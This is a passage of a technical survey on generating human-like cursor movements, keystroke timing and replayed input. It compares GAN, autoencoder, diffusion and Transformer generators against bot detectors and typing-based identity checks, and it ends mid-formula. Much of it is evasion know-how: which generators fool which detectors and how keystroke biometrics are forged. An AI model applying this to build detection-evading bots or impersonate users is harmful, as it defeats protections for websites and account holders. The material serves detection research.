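In *Evasive Bots Masquerading as Human Beings on the Web* (2013), Jin, Offutt and Zheng presented a bot that learned its timing and directions from people. They recorded 35 people using five web applications for email, social networking, news and blogging. They fitted seven standard distributions, such as the normal and the log-normal, to three measurements: pauses between clicks, pauses between keystrokes, and the angle of movement from one action to the next. For each application, the bot used the distribution whose histogram came closest to the human one.

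No single distribution was best everywhere. Angles were the hardest to imitate because people's angles were so consistent that small differences stood out. None of the seven distributions reliably avoided an alarm, though the match was close in two of the five applications.

Jin and colleagues argued that bots this similar to people would evade any existing detector. But for timing and angles, they only compared histograms and did not run a detector. A histogram ignores order, so a bot that produced human pauses in a random sequence would still match it. They also suggested detecting bots by checking how much behavior varies across visitors, since they expected bots to vary less than people.

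Goßen and colleagues built HLISA for researchers who measure the web with automated browsers. It replaces Selenium's straight cursor paths with Bézier curves that have acceleration, deceleration and jitter, and it scatters clicks around the center of the target. They describe an arms race in which detectors first look for impossible behavior, such as superhuman speed, and then for deviations from human averages. Detectors next check whether a visitor's habits are consistent with each other, for example whether faster movements go with less accurate clicks. Finally, they compare visitors with the known habits of a specific person, which may conflict with privacy law.

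Under this scheme, a detector would have to check whether habits are consistent to catch HLISA reliably. This argument is conceptual, since Goßen and colleagues did not test the tool's movements against any behavioral detector. Their movement data came only from themselves, and they describe their group as white, male, Western European and highly educated.

### Bézier curves compared with neural networks

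In *Egérdinamika-alapú bot detektálás* ("Mouse Dynamics-based Bot Detection"), Kovács and Antal compared a Bézier generator with two neural networks. The Bézier generator came from a public software package and included adjustments to make its movements more human. One network was an autoencoder that learned to turn straight lines into human-like paths. The other, TimeGAN, learned to produce sequences that a second network could not distinguish from real ones.

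The human data came from 120 people who played a browser game that required them to move the cursor to shapes and click or drag them. Kovács and Antal trained four anomaly detectors on 18,308 human movements and no artificial ones. They then tested each detector on 5,919 human movements and the same number from each generator, with every decision based on ten movements. The table gives the AUC, so lower values mean a more successful imitation:

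| Detector | Bézier | TimeGAN | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Isolation forest | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

The autoencoder was the hardest to detect in every row. The Bézier curves were the easiest to detect for three of the four detectors, but TimeGAN was much easier for the one-class support vector machine.

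The comparison between them is also uneven. The Bézier and autoencoder paths had the same start points, end points and number of samples as the human movements, while every TimeGAN path had 32 samples. A detector could have relied on that difference instead of the quality of the movement. The same 120 people supplied both the training and test data, in separate sessions, which may have raised the AUCs.

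These detectors were trained only on human movements, so retraining would probably improve them. Nilforushan and colleagues' retrained detectors reached an AUC of 0.9999 on hand-written cursor tools in 2026.

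## How do neural networks generate cursor paths?

With curves and motor models, a programmer has to choose many values, such as how far a path bends and how many corrections it contains. A neural network can learn these from recordings of people. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its output resembles the recordings, so the developer doesn't have to define what makes a movement human. The designs differ mainly in how training measures this resemblance, which heavily affects the result.

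### The generator and the discriminator

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks that train against each other. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014. The generator turns random numbers into artificial paths. The discriminator receives human and artificial paths and estimates the probability that each one is human. Both networks train on the same quantity:

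V = average of log D(x) over human paths + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs

Here z is a list of random numbers, G(z) is the path the generator makes from it, and D is the discriminator's estimate. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives 0.9 to a human path and 0.2 to an artificial one, the two terms add up to −0.33. If it can't tell them apart and so gives both 0.5, they add up to −1.39.

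For any given generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(x) = p_human(x) / (p_human(x) + p_generator(x)),

so a path that is three times as common among people as in the generator's output gets 0.75. If training used this ideal discriminator at every step and reached the lowest possible V, the generator's paths would have exactly the same distribution as human ones. No detector could then do better than guessing.

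A real discriminator falls well short of that ideal. It is a network of limited size trained on a limited number of recordings, and it corrects the generator only where it detects a difference. If it receives only positions at equal time steps, for example, it can't detect that the artificial paths lack the irregular gaps between real browser events, but a detector that receives the timestamps can. The generator may also produce the same few paths over and over because the current discriminator accepts them, a fault called mode collapse. Each path looks fine alone, but a site that compares visits will find the repeats.

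The same caution applies to results from any single detector. *Generating Human-like Motion to Defeat Interaction-Based CAPTCHAs* (2024) describes a network that generated 10,000 paths to the same destinations as 10,000 human paths. A one-class detector, trained only on human paths, accepted 89.25% of the generated paths as human. But the detector used only two features, so most faults in a path could not affect its classification.

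### GAN paths compared with hand-written curves

Acien and colleagues compared GAN-generated paths and rule-based curves with the same human data for their detector, BeCAPTCHA-Mouse. The human data came from an earlier dataset, in which 58 people repeatedly clicked eight buttons in a fixed order over 30 to 90 days. The benchmark contains 15,000 paths: about 5,000 human, 5,000 rule-based and 5,000 GAN-generated. Each human path runs from one click to the next.

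The rules combined three shapes with three speed profiles: constant speed, acceleration, and acceleration followed by deceleration. The GAN's generator turned 100 random numbers into a sequence of positions at 200 per second, the rate of the human recordings. Both of the GAN's networks, the generator and the discriminator, were LSTMs, which process a sequence one step at a time and retain information from earlier steps. In each round, the researchers updated the generator while holding the discriminator fixed, then updated the discriminator, which would otherwise drift toward labeling everything human. The finished paths looked convincing, with a fast start and small corrections near the end.

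For detection, the researchers summarized the six parameters of each movement's sigma-lognormal pulses. They took the maximum, minimum and mean of each parameter separately for the first and second halves of the movement, which gives 36 numbers. These and the number of pulses make up the 37 "neuromotor" features. The researchers also tried six simpler "global" features from earlier work: duration, straight-line distance, path length, average angle, average speed and path efficiency. The classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

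The table gives the accuracy of forests trained on all eight movement directions. Each range covers the three speed profiles:

| Features | Straight lines | Quadratic curves | Logarithmic curves | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuromotor (37) | 98.7–99.3% | 94.7–96.9% | 94.7–96.3% | 98.0% |
| Global (6) | 99.6–99.7% | 95.3–96.8% | 96.5–97.3% | 99.8% |
| Both | 99.7–99.9% | 98.0–99.0% | 98.2–98.9% | 99.7% |

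The detectors caught the GAN paths more easily than the curved rule-based ones in every row of the table. Acien and colleagues trained a separate random forest on each generator's output, so each detector had seen the kind of path it was tested on. They call the result surprising and suggest that GANs introduce patterns of their own.

Those patterns may be easy to detect. A detector using only the six global features caught the GAN paths with 99.8% accuracy, without examining fine details of muscle control. This is possibly because every rule-based path ran between a chosen start and end, while the GAN received only random numbers, so its paths may have had unusual lengths or directions.

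The abstract's main figure is an average accuracy of 93% on highly realistic paths, with each decision based on a single movement. When each forest handled only one direction, accuracy averaged about 93% for logarithmic curves, which agrees with the abstract, and about 98% for the GAN. Short movements were harder to classify because they contain less acceleration, deceleration and correction. All these figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers split the paths at random and the same 58 people could appear in both training and test data.

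The experiment is better evidence about this GAN than about GANs in general. When Acien and colleagues reused the trained discriminator as a detector, it still recognized GAN paths with 96.8% accuracy. Training had therefore stopped far from the point where the discriminator can only guess, and the generator had probably not fooled even the network it trained against.

*BeCAPTCHA*, the sister study on phone swipes, had 600 people complete short tasks on their own phones and drag a button to the right after each one. Unlike in the mouse study, GAN swipes were harder to detect than handcrafted ones, even for detectors trained on GAN swipes. But the handcrafted swipes were a weak baseline, because they were perfectly straight, with a path efficiency of exactly 1, and their accelerometer readings were random numbers from a normal distribution. A detector that used both touchscreen and accelerometer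 data made no errors on them, even when trained only on human swipes.

The GAN swipes were instead too smooth. Human swipes contain abrupt changes of direction, while the GAN's followed gentle, roughly parabolic arcs and so took a longer path to cover a given distance. The GAN did better than straight lines with random sensor noise but worse than curves the researchers had fitted to human movements, so the two studies don't show that neural networks imitate people better or worse than rules do.

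### Autoencoders that bend a straight line

A GAN given random input can produce paths with the wrong lengths and directions. Starting from something closer to a real movement may help. Acien and colleagues suggested feeding their rule-based paths into the GAN instead of random numbers. *SapiAgent* (Antal, Buza and Fejer, 2021) used a similar idea with an autoencoder.

An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. Kovács and Antal explain that SapiAgent's network instead learns to turn a straight line into an irregular path like a person's. To generate a path, a program draws a line from the cursor to the target, and the network bends it. Antal and colleagues found these paths more realistic than Bézier curves and the output of ordinary autoencoders. Of the two architectures they tried, the one that applies small sliding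 filters to groups of neighboring points produced more human-like paths than the one that processes the points in sequence.

This autoencoder came closest to human movement in the comparison with Bézier curves and TimeGAN. However, the detectors in that test used 29 features derived from the distances between successive points, without timestamps, so a path with a human shape but unnatural timing could have passed.

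Autoencoders can also suffer from averaging. Suppose half of all people bend a certain movement 20 pixels upward and the other half bend it 20 pixels downward. If training penalizes the squared distance between the network's path and the human one, the single path with the lowest average penalty is a straight line that nobody drew. The same effect would smooth away small jerks and corrections, since these occur at different points in different recordings. Kovács and Antal observed that artificial paths have smoother displacements than human ones and gave their detectors four features to measure this. Averaging is a plausible cause, although a network can produce smooth paths for other reasons.

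SapiAgent was trained on recordings of the same 120 people who supplied the human data for that comparison. According to Sapientia University's *The SapiMouse database*, they had to complete as many mouse operations as possible in three minutes, and then again in one minute. A network trained on these sessions learns how people move when they hurry, which may look out of place on a page that most visitors read slowly.

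### Diffusion and the control of complexity

A diffusion model avoids the single averaged answer by starting from different random points each time. During training, the developer mixes human paths with increasing amounts of noise:

x_t = √a_t × x₀ + √(1 − a_t) × ε

Here x₀ is the human path and ε is random noise. The value of a_t falls from nearly 1, where the path is almost intact, to nearly 0, where only noise remains. The network learns to estimate the noise in each mixture. To generate a path, a program starts with random points and removes the estimated noise in many small steps.

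Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *DMTG*, adapted this method to cursor movement. They argued that GANs and autoencoders get local details wrong and can't produce movements in different personal styles. Their main addition is a control for complexity. In their account, the process starts with scattered points and would end with a straight line if it ran to completion. Human-like paths lie between the two, so DMTG stops when the path has the requested length.

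The model expresses path length as a ratio to the straight-line distance, the inverse of path efficiency. A movement that travels 660 pixels to cover 600 has a ratio of 1.1. During training, one penalty grows with the gap between the requested and actual ratios, and another with the distance from a human path. Liu and colleagues justify using length by showing that it rises with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the points are. Length is a crude measure of style, because a path with many small wiggles can be as long as one with a single overshoot.

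With such a control, a program could give each visit a different degree of irregularity and avoid the cluster of near-identical bots that fixed parameters produce. But it would have to request values that match those of real people. Liu and colleagues found that values between 0.2 and 0.3 on a rescaled version of the control matched human data most closely. They drew values between 0.3 and 0.8 for their main tests.

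Liu and colleagues trained on one million human paths from two sources, the SapiMouse recordings and the mouse traces in Open Images, a collection of annotated photographs. Kovács and Antal counted about 24,000 movements in SapiMouse. If Liu and colleagues divided the recordings in a similar way and used each movement once, at least 97% of their training paths came from Open Images. Tracing parts of a photograph is a different task from aiming at a button, so much of the training data may not represent ordinary clicking.

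### How well DMTG imitates people

Liu and colleagues compared DMTG with five other methods: a GAN in the style of BeCAPTCHA-Mouse, SapiAgent, Bézier curves, evenly spaced straight lines, and an open-source tool that sets cursor speed by Fitts' law. They report that detectors were on average 4.75 to 9.73% less accurate against DMTG than against the other methods.

In one test, ten types of detector were each retrained to distinguish human paths from those of one generator at a time. Their average accuracy was 89% for DMTG, 94% for the open-source tool and between 98% and nearly 100% for the other four. DMTG was the best imitation in this comparison, but the detectors still caught most of its paths. With equal numbers of human and artificial samples, 89% accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.78 between human and DMTG paths.

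In a second test, the detectors trained on cursor paths from people and all six generators at once. Accuracy against DMTG fell to around 80%. Liu and colleagues argue that this test is more realistic because a real site faces many kinds of bots. A site could also run several specialized detectors side by side and keep the higher accuracy, but their false alarms would add up.

Several detectors made more mistakes with evenly spaced straight lines than with paths from the GAN or SapiAgent, even though straight lines should be the easiest to recognize. Perhaps many of the human paths in this data were nearly straight, or the rescaling that Liu and colleagues applied before testing removed useful differences. In either case, the same detectors might do better against DMTG with other human data.

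The comparison does support Acien and colleagues' conclusion that GAN paths are easier to catch than simple curves. It also shows that detectors trained on SapiAgent's paths caught them about 98% of the time, even though SapiAgent had come closest to human movement when detectors were trained only on human data.

Liu and colleagues attribute detectors' lower accuracy against DMTG to how its cursor paths accelerate. People accelerate a mouse differently when they push it away than when they pull it back, and DMTG reproduced this difference while the GAN did not. Liu and colleagues did not test whether reproducing it caused the lower detection accuracy.

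The DMTG paper also reports that DMTG did far better than its rivals against commercial CAPTCHA services, and nearly as well as people. However, it withholds the methods and detailed results of those tests, citing copyright and proprietary restrictions, so nobody can check this claim. The published results have been hard to check as well. In 2026, Nilforushan and colleagues could not find a public version of DMTG or rebuild it from the available documentation. They also asked for the code and data of BeCAPTCHA-Mouse twice in October of that year and had received no reply by November 2. They therefore compared their own mouse model with neither system.

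### Drawing each time gap and then each step

BeCAPTCHA-Mouse's GAN and DMTG both produce lists of positions without times, so a program has to send the positions at a fixed rate or add timestamps by some other rule. This loses the connection between time and distance. At 600 pixels per second, a cursor moves 10 pixels in 17 milliseconds and 30 pixels in 50 milliseconds. If a program picks the time and distance between positions independently, it may combine a short time with a long distance and create an artificial jump in speed.

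Nilforushan and colleagues designed their model, MouseGen, to generate both together. It is a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it builds a movement one event at a time. It first draws the time gap before the next event. It then draws the horizontal and vertical step with that gap as part of its input, and moves on to the next gap:

p(movement) = product over all i of p(gapᵢ | everything before) × p(stepᵢ | gapᵢ, everything before)

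The network also receives the displacement to the target and the number of events, which a program samples from human recordings. A third input is a short list of numbers that stays the same for the whole movement. During training, a second network produces this list by compressing a human movement, so the list comes to represent properties of the whole movement. To generate a new movement, the program fills the list with new random numbers instead. This design is called a conditional variational autoencoder.

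MouseGen represents time gaps in whole milliseconds and cursor steps in whole pixels, and gives each possible value a probability. This deals with the averaging problem. If half of all people go up at a certain point and half go down, the network can assign 50% to each direction and pick one at random. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so the path can continue in the chosen direction.

Researchers trained MouseGen, a neural mouse generator, on the Boğaziçi Mouse Dynamics Dataset and measured an AUC of 0.72 for it. They used different people's data for the training, validation and test sets, a precaution that BeCAPTCHA-Mouse's random split lacked.

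### Landing on the target

A generated cursor path has to end on the button. Recorded paths always end where the person clicked, but a network that draws random steps may finish anywhere, and small errors accumulate over dozens of events. The simplest fix is to jump to the target at the end. If a path stops 10 pixels short and 10 pixels too high, this adds a 14-pixel jump where a person would be moving slowest.

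Generators differ in how they make a path start and end at the right points. Acien and colleagues fitted their rule-based curves through both endpoints, which is exact but only works for simple formulas. SapiAgent gets the endpoints from the straight line it receives as input, but its output isn't constrained to keep them. Liu and colleagues found slight jitter in SapiAgent's output at points that should have stayed fixed, which caused errors at the start of its paths. DMTG places the start and the target in the initial noise and fills in the points between them.

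MouseGen corrects the path after generating it. If the path has L steps and should cover the displacement d, the corrected steps are

new stepₖ = stepₖ + (d − sum of all steps) / L.

If a path of 50 steps misses the target by 10 pixels horizontally and 10 vertically, changing each step by 0.2 pixels in each direction makes the path end exactly on the target. Dividing the correction equally gives the smallest sum of squared changes of any correction that reaches the target. The method works with any network that outputs steps, and the network can be trained with the correction applied.

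Spreading the correction equally across all steps can distort the path. If the path were 100 pixels short, every step would grow by 2 pixels, including the last ones, where a person may move only 1 pixel at a time. The correction therefore works best when the network's path already ends close to the target, and MouseGen's network receives the displacement from the start. If a corrected path leaves the browser window, the program discards it and generates another. In 12,000 generated movements, Nilforushan and colleagues found none that left the window and no steps of zero length.

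### Generated paths as training data

To measure how much generated paths help a detector, Acien and colleagues trained one support vector machine only on human movements and another on human and generated ones, and tested both on all ten kinds of artificial path:

| Features | Trained on people only | Trained on people and generated paths |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 66.3% | 96.6% |
| Neuromotor | 64.4% | 89.8% |
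| Both | 59.9% | 98.2% |

Adding features worsened the detector trained only on human data but improved the one whose training included bots. Human data alone doesn't show which of the 43 features bots tend to get wrong, so extra features may just create more ways for a person to look unusual.

As in the earlier comparison on artificial typing, the same generators supplied the training and test data, so the right-hand column overstates the benefit for a site that faces unknown bots. Training on one generator and testing on another is fairer. BeCAPTCHA-Mouse's GAN discriminator was trained without rule-based paths, yet it classified human and rule-based paths with 89.9% accuracy. Smaller discriminators were 56.8 to 81.4% accurate. In *BeCAPTCHA*, a detector trained on GAN swipes had an equal error rate of 7.2% on handcrafted ones.

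In both cases, the unseen generator was simple. In the reverse test, detectors that Nilforushan and colleagues trained on hand-written cursor tools did no better than guessing against MouseGen. Generated paths can also be used to test existing detectors. *Web bot detection evasion using generative adversarial networks* (Iliou, Kostoulas and colleagues, 2021) used GANs this way.

A site may not need many samples from a new generator to train a detector for it. In experiments by Acien and colleagues, the classifiers that used computed features reached their best accuracy with 500 training samples, half of them human. Neural networks that worked directly on cursor positions needed at least 2,000 samples to do as well.

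## How is human-like typing generated?

Generated typing has to produce an exact text, whereas a generated cursor movement can take many paths to its target. The typing program has to determine which keys to press and release, and when.

The same text can be typed with different sequences of keys. Someone who wants to write "hello" may type "hekl", notice the slip, press Backspace twice and type "llo". That takes nine keys, or 18 press and release events, when ten events would have been enough. Nilforushan and colleagues use the ratio of needed to actual events, here 0.56, as a feature called event efficiency. They also count how many characters a person types after an error before starting to correct it, which is one in this example. A program that inserts random slips and always deletes them at once would have a count of zero every time, whereas people sometimes notice a slip late. Rollover,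 in which a person presses the next key before releasing the last one, also affects the order of events.

### Four ways to type "bot"

*Robustness of keystroke-dynamics based biometrics against synthetic forgeries* (Stefan, Shu and Yao, 2012) includes the log of a person typing the word "bot". The table compares that log with three invented versions. The last two use hold times and intervals from six other recordings of the word in the same paper. All times are in milliseconds.

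| Event | Person | Fixed delays | Independent random delays | Context-dependent delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release b | 94 | 90 | 127 | 101 |
| Press o | 158 | 120 | 63 | 117 |
| Release o | 224 | 210 | 138 | 205 |
| Press t | 215 | 240 | 253 | 199 |
| Release t | 317 | 330 | 347 | 288 |

The person pressed "t" 9 milliseconds before releasing "o". With fixed delays, the keys never overlap and the two inter-key intervals are identical.

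Every value in the column of independent random delays comes from a human recording, but some are in the wrong place. The program presses "o" 64 milliseconds before it releases "b", an overlap that occurs in none of the seven recordings. It then waits 190 milliseconds before pressing "t", although the longest recorded interval between "o" and "t" is 130 milliseconds.

The context-dependent version draws the interval between "b" and "o" only from recorded intervals between those letters, and does the same for "o" and "t". This produces a short overlap between "o" and "t", as in four of the seven recordings. But it draws the two intervals separately, whereas in the recordings the three slowest intervals between "b" and "o" are followed by the three fastest between "o" and "t". Seven recordings are too few to establish a rule, but a generator would have to take earlier intervals into account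 to reproduce such a pattern.

Fixed delays between keystrokes are easy to detect. In *A Hybrid CAPTCHA Combining Generative AI with Keystroke Dynamics*, Aghaei Nia (2025) tested a bot that pressed a key every 50 milliseconds. A rule requiring the intervals to have a standard deviation above 20 milliseconds caught the bot in all 50 trials. Delays drawn uniformly at random between 50 and 150 milliseconds would pass, because their standard deviation is about 29 milliseconds. Aghaei Nia acknowledges that random delays call for a better detector.

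### Timing models

The simplest timing model pools the intervals between keystrokes from many people and draws each new interval from the pool. Its main fault is that it mixes fast and slow typists, just as a cursor generator can mix fast and slow mouse users. If half of all people type one key every 100 milliseconds and the other half type one every 300, nearly every sample of 30 pooled intervals will average close to 200 milliseconds, even though nobody types at that speed.

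A separate distribution for each user avoids this, but it still doesn't account for which keys the person presses. Dhakal and colleagues found that the speed of letter pairs typed with different hands or fingers predicts overall typing speed better than the speed of repeated letters does. A University of Cambridge summary of their study describes very fast "trills" for frequent combinations such as "the".

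One way to include the keys is to add a correction for each pair. Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, used

interval = μ + σz + c(previous key, next key),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of human intervals, z is a random number from the standard normal distribution, and c comes from published tables of letter-pair times.

Separate distributions for each user and key pair would be more precise, but they need a lot of data. The 26 letters and the space bar form 729 pairs. Each volunteer in Dhakal and colleagues' study typed 15 sentences of at most 70 characters, which gives fewer than two keystrokes per pair on average, and many pairs never occur.

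A neural network can apply what it learns from some people and key pairs to others. Condrey also trained an LSTM on 5,000 typing sessions. For each keystroke, the LSTM takes the keys so far and the earlier intervals and outputs a probability distribution for the next interval. The program draws the interval from this distribution.

### BeCAPTCHA-Type

DeAlcala and colleagues compared generators of different kinds on the same data, Dhakal and colleagues' 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 people. Each volunteer memorized sentences and typed them as fast as possible. DeAlcala and colleagues used 100,000 people to build the generators and kept the other 68,000 for testing. They tried three methods:

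- The *universal model* has one distribution for each timing feature, estimated from everyone. To estimate it, the researchers placed a narrow normal curve on each recorded value and averaged the curves. The program draws the hold time of each key, and the gap between its release and the next press, independently of each other.
- The *user-dependent model* works the same way but has separate distributions for each person.
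- The *generative neural network* receives a key and outputs the parameters of a distribution, such as a mean and a standard deviation, from which the program draws a time. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded times, which avoids the averaging that a squared-error penalty causes.

All three take the key sequence from a human sample and replace its timing. The human and generated samples therefore contain the same text, so a detector can't tell them apart by content.

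The detectors received the first 30 keystrokes of each sentence. A one-class support vector machine was trained only on human typing. The other four detectors were trained on human and generated typing from 20, 100 or 500 people, with 15 samples of each kind per person. The table gives the accuracy for 20 and then 500 people when the detectors weren't given the identities of the keys. Guessing would give 50%.

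| Detector | Universal | User-dependent | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine (human data only) | 43%, 53% | 43%, 53% | 49%, 53% |
| Support vector machine | 89%, 100% | 79%, 93% | 88%, 99% |
| Random forest | 94%, 100% | 87%, 94% | 95%, 99% |
| LSTM | 53%, 100% | 50%, 93% | 53%, 100% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 68%, 70% | 65%, 64% | 68%, 68% |

Gaussian naive Bayes, which ignores correlations between timing features, performed poorly, and 25 times as much training data hardly changed its accuracy. The other three classifiers can use combinations of features, and all reached at least 93% accuracy. The generators therefore produced fairly realistic individual values but unrealistic relations between them.

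User-dependent typing was the hardest to detect, even though this model doesn't account for which keys are pressed. DeAlcala and colleagues conclude that keeping timings consistent with each other matters more than matching them to the keys. Matching still matters if the detector can check it. The LSTM's error on user-dependent typing fell from 7% to 1% when it also received the key identities.

These detectors had trained on output from the same generator that produced the test samples. In a second experiment, they trained on typing from the universal model and were tested on typing from the neural network. The random forest's accuracy was 84% after training on 20 people, 68% after 100 and 51% after 500. With more data, it probably learned finer details of the universal model's typing that the neural network's did not share. The LSTM reached 99% with 500 people. When the detectors trained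 on the neural network's typing and were tested on the universal model's, the forest reached 94% and the LSTM 100%.

The LSTM's good transfer is weaker evidence than it seems, because the LSTM may have learned a fault that both generators share. Both draw each timing independently and mix the habits of many people. DeAlcala and colleagues left the user-dependent model, which has only part of this fault, out of the experiment. Their main goal for future work is a generator that accounts for both the typist and the keys.

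### Forging one person's typing

Most earlier work on artificial typing targeted systems that check whether the account's owner is at the keyboard, rather than bot detectors. Stefan and colleagues built an owner-checking system and two bots to attack it. GaussianBot drew each hold time and gap between keys from a normal distribution, while NoiseBot added uniform noise to an average. The attacker had recordings of other people typing but not of the owner. The system accepted about 1.5% of the forged samples, compared with 4.2% of samples from people other than the owner.

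Stefan and colleagues took this as evidence that keystroke checks resist such attacks. But they trained the classifier on samples from the same bot they tested it against, and neither bot could produce rollover. They argued that building a bot with rollover would take too much effort.

In *Spoofing key-press latencies with a generative keystroke dynamics model*, Monaco, Ali and Tappert (2015) assumed that the attacker could observe when the victim pressed keys, but not which ones. Network traffic can reveal these timings, for example, when someone types commands to a remote computer. Their model of typing has two states, active and passive, each with its own distribution of times between key presses. A version with eight parameters reproduced every user's overall distribution of these times almost perfectly.

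The attack first uses the model to find the intervals that belong to active typing. The time from one key to the next depends on how far apart the keys are, so the attacker uses these intervals to estimate the victim's average time for each distance and then generates timings for a new text.

Monaco and colleagues tested the attack on 129 people, using four samples of about 750 keystrokes from each. The identity check had an equal error rate of 7.5% against people who did not try to imitate the owner, and 12.9% against the forgeries. According to the paper's abstract, observing at least 50 keystrokes doubled the attack's chance of success on average, and some users were much more vulnerable than others. The forgeries contained only the times of key presses, so a check that also used hold times would have had more information.

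Others assumed an attacker with samples of the victim's typing. González, Calot and colleagues (2022), in *Towards liveness detection in keystroke dynamics*, argue that testing only against people who don't try to imitate the victim is too optimistic. They generated each timing from the preceding keys and the victim's recorded times. They then trained a second detector on these forgeries to check whether a person typed the sample at all. Lotto, Marchiori and Conti (2026), in *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk*, report that this detector identifies forgeries by their overly smooth timing distributions.

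Neural networks have since replaced some of the hand-built models. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Network for keystroke presentation attack* (2022) describes a GAN that imitates one user's typing of free text. In the paper's test, TypeNet, a neural network that verifies identity by comparing typing samples, matched the forgeries to the user's real samples about 95% of the time, roughly as often as it matched two forgeries to each other.

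Acien, Morales and colleagues (2025) built another GAN, KeyGAN, for medical research on how Parkinson's disease affects typing. It fooled TypeNet better than a weak baseline, a generator that drew timings from a normal distribution. More usefully for medical research, KeyGAN's output could replace almost 20% of the real Parkinson's samples in a training set without lowering accuracy on real data. KeyGAN generates timings without the keys they belong to, so a program could not type a requested text from its output alone.

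### Passing as one person or as any person

These results provide little evidence about whether a bot detector would catch the same typing. An identity check should reject anyone other than the account's owner, so a forgery has to closely match one person's habits. Lotto and colleagues note that the attacker has a broader target with a bot detector, which has to accept people it has never encountered, so any timing pattern it classifies as human is enough.

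Generated typing can also pass an identity check but still be recognizable as automated. If the check compares only the average times of common letter pairs, a program that repeats the owner's averages exactly would match very well, but its lack of variation would show that no person was typing.

Condrey's experiments show that a wide range of generated typing can pass a detector that is not retrained. Condrey trained five classifiers to separate 13,000 human sessions from simulated bots that waited between 30 and 80 milliseconds after each key, which they did perfectly (AUC 1.000). Condrey then tested the same classifiers on three generators: independent draws from human intervals, the formula with letter-pair corrections, and the LSTM. The classifiers labeled at least 99.8% of this typing as human.

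The main reason is that the simulated bots were very simple. Condrey measured how much intervals vary by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. This ratio averaged 0.99 for people and 0.15 for the simulated bots, so a cutoff of 0.27 separated the two groups. The three generators averaged between 0.58 and 0.88, far above the cutoff but below the human average.

A stricter cutoff of 0.8 would have stopped 96.5% of the independent draws and everything from the letter-pair formula. But 59% of the LSTM's sessions would still have passed, and the detector would have rejected 16.3% of people. Condrey did not retrain the classifiers on the three generators, so the 99.8% doesn't show that the typing was hard to distinguish from a person's.

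### KeyboardGen

Most of the generators above add timing to a key sequence that comes from elsewhere. Nilforushan and colleagues' KeyboardGen, the companion to their mouse model MouseGen, receives only the text and generates both the keys and their timing. It works in three steps:

1. The program draws a short list of random numbers, z, that represents a typing style.
2. One network generates the sequence of key presses and releases, one event at a time, from the text and z.
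3. A second network generates the time gap before each event from the finished sequence, the earlier gaps and the same z.

As a formula, this is

p(events, gaps | text) = ∫ p(z) × p(events | text, z) × p(gaps | events, z) dz.

KeyboardGen learns z from human recordings in the same way as MouseGen learns the numbers that describe a whole movement.

The shared style variable prevents a mismatch between the keys and their timing. Suppose fast typists make many slips and slow typists make few. A generator that chose speed and error rate independently would often produce slow typing full of slips. Its speeds and error rates could each match the human distribution, but a detector that checks them together would find combinations that are rare in people. The same applies to corrections, since someone who notices slips late may also pause differently before pressing Backspace.

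To choose the next event, the first network also receives the number of characters that already match the text, the number of wrong characters after them, and which keys are down. A filter excludes physically impossible events, such as releasing a key that is not down. It still allows slips and corrections, and it lets several keys be down at once so that KeyboardGen can produce rollover and capital letters.

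The filter does not guarantee the right text. KeyboardGen reproduced 18,895 of 18,930 texts (99.82%) exactly on the first attempt. Neither these texts nor the people who had typed them appeared in the training data. The figure measures only whether the final text is correct, so a script with fixed delays and no typing errors could reach 100%.

Nilforushan and colleagues tested the effect of two design choices by removing them and retraining a detector on the output. The detector used 19 features, including speed, hold times, rollover and error handling. Sharing z between keys and timing lowered its AUC by 7.58 percentage points, even though the second network already receives the whole key sequence and could infer part of the style from its typos. This supports the argument about mismatches. The detector could still distinguish the full model's typing from people's, with an AUC of 0.68.

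The other choice is how the second network represents time. It describes each gap with a mixture of log-normal curves, which suit typing because most gaps are short and a few are very long. The recordings are in whole milliseconds, so training calculates the probability that a gap fell within its recorded millisecond, instead of the curve's height at one exact point. This lowered the AUC by 4.08 points. It probably matters most for very short gaps, such as the 9 milliseconds between pressing "t" and releasing "o" in the example above, because on a logarithmic scale 1 and 2 milliseconds are as far apart as 100 and 200. Nilforushan and colleagues report both effects for only one of their three divisions of the data, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

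Nilforushan and colleagues trained KeyboardGen on the same recordings as BeCAPTCHA-Type, in which people copied whole sentences at full speed. Web form entries are often just a name or a search term, so the researchers also trained it on words and fragments cut from the sentences. They warn that people may type a word differently when it stands alone.

People also compose text on websites, which adds pauses for thought. In figures Condrey cites, the variability of intervals between keystrokes differed by 1.28 standard deviations between composing a text and copying a fixed phrase, but by only 0.14 between composing and copying whole essays. Recordings of people copying longer texts may therefore be a reasonable substitute for recordings of people composing, but a generator could match this variability and still put its long pauses in the middle of words.

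## What happens when recorded human input is replayed?

A detector can look for mistakes in a generator's imitation of human input. Replay avoids this problem by sending input that a person really made. In *Blog or block*, Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2013) describe a bot that records someone filling in a form and later repeats the recording on other form pages. They considered it probably the hardest to detect of the bots then posting spam comments on blogs.

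Replayed input is hard to detect from the shape of individual movements because a person produced the curves, tremor and corrections. If an attacker had recordings from a representative group of people and replayed each one only once, on the page where it was recorded, the replayed traces would have the same distribution as human ones. No detector that scores traces one at a time could then do better than guessing.

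Actual attackers fall short of this in two ways. They reuse recordings, so a site may receive the same trace twice, and they replay them on pages with different layouts, so the cursor may miss the buttons. The second problem is smaller on sites with standard layouts, and Chu and colleagues note that the uniform forms of popular blog software make replay possible. The replaying software can also leave signs of its own, which matters for tests like that of Choudhary and colleagues, who sent recorded human input through browser automation.

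### Fitting a recorded path to a new target

A program can rotate, scale and shift a recorded path so that it ends on a new target. Zhu and colleagues do this for phone swipes with the formula

p′ = s × R(θ) × (p − recorded start) + new start,

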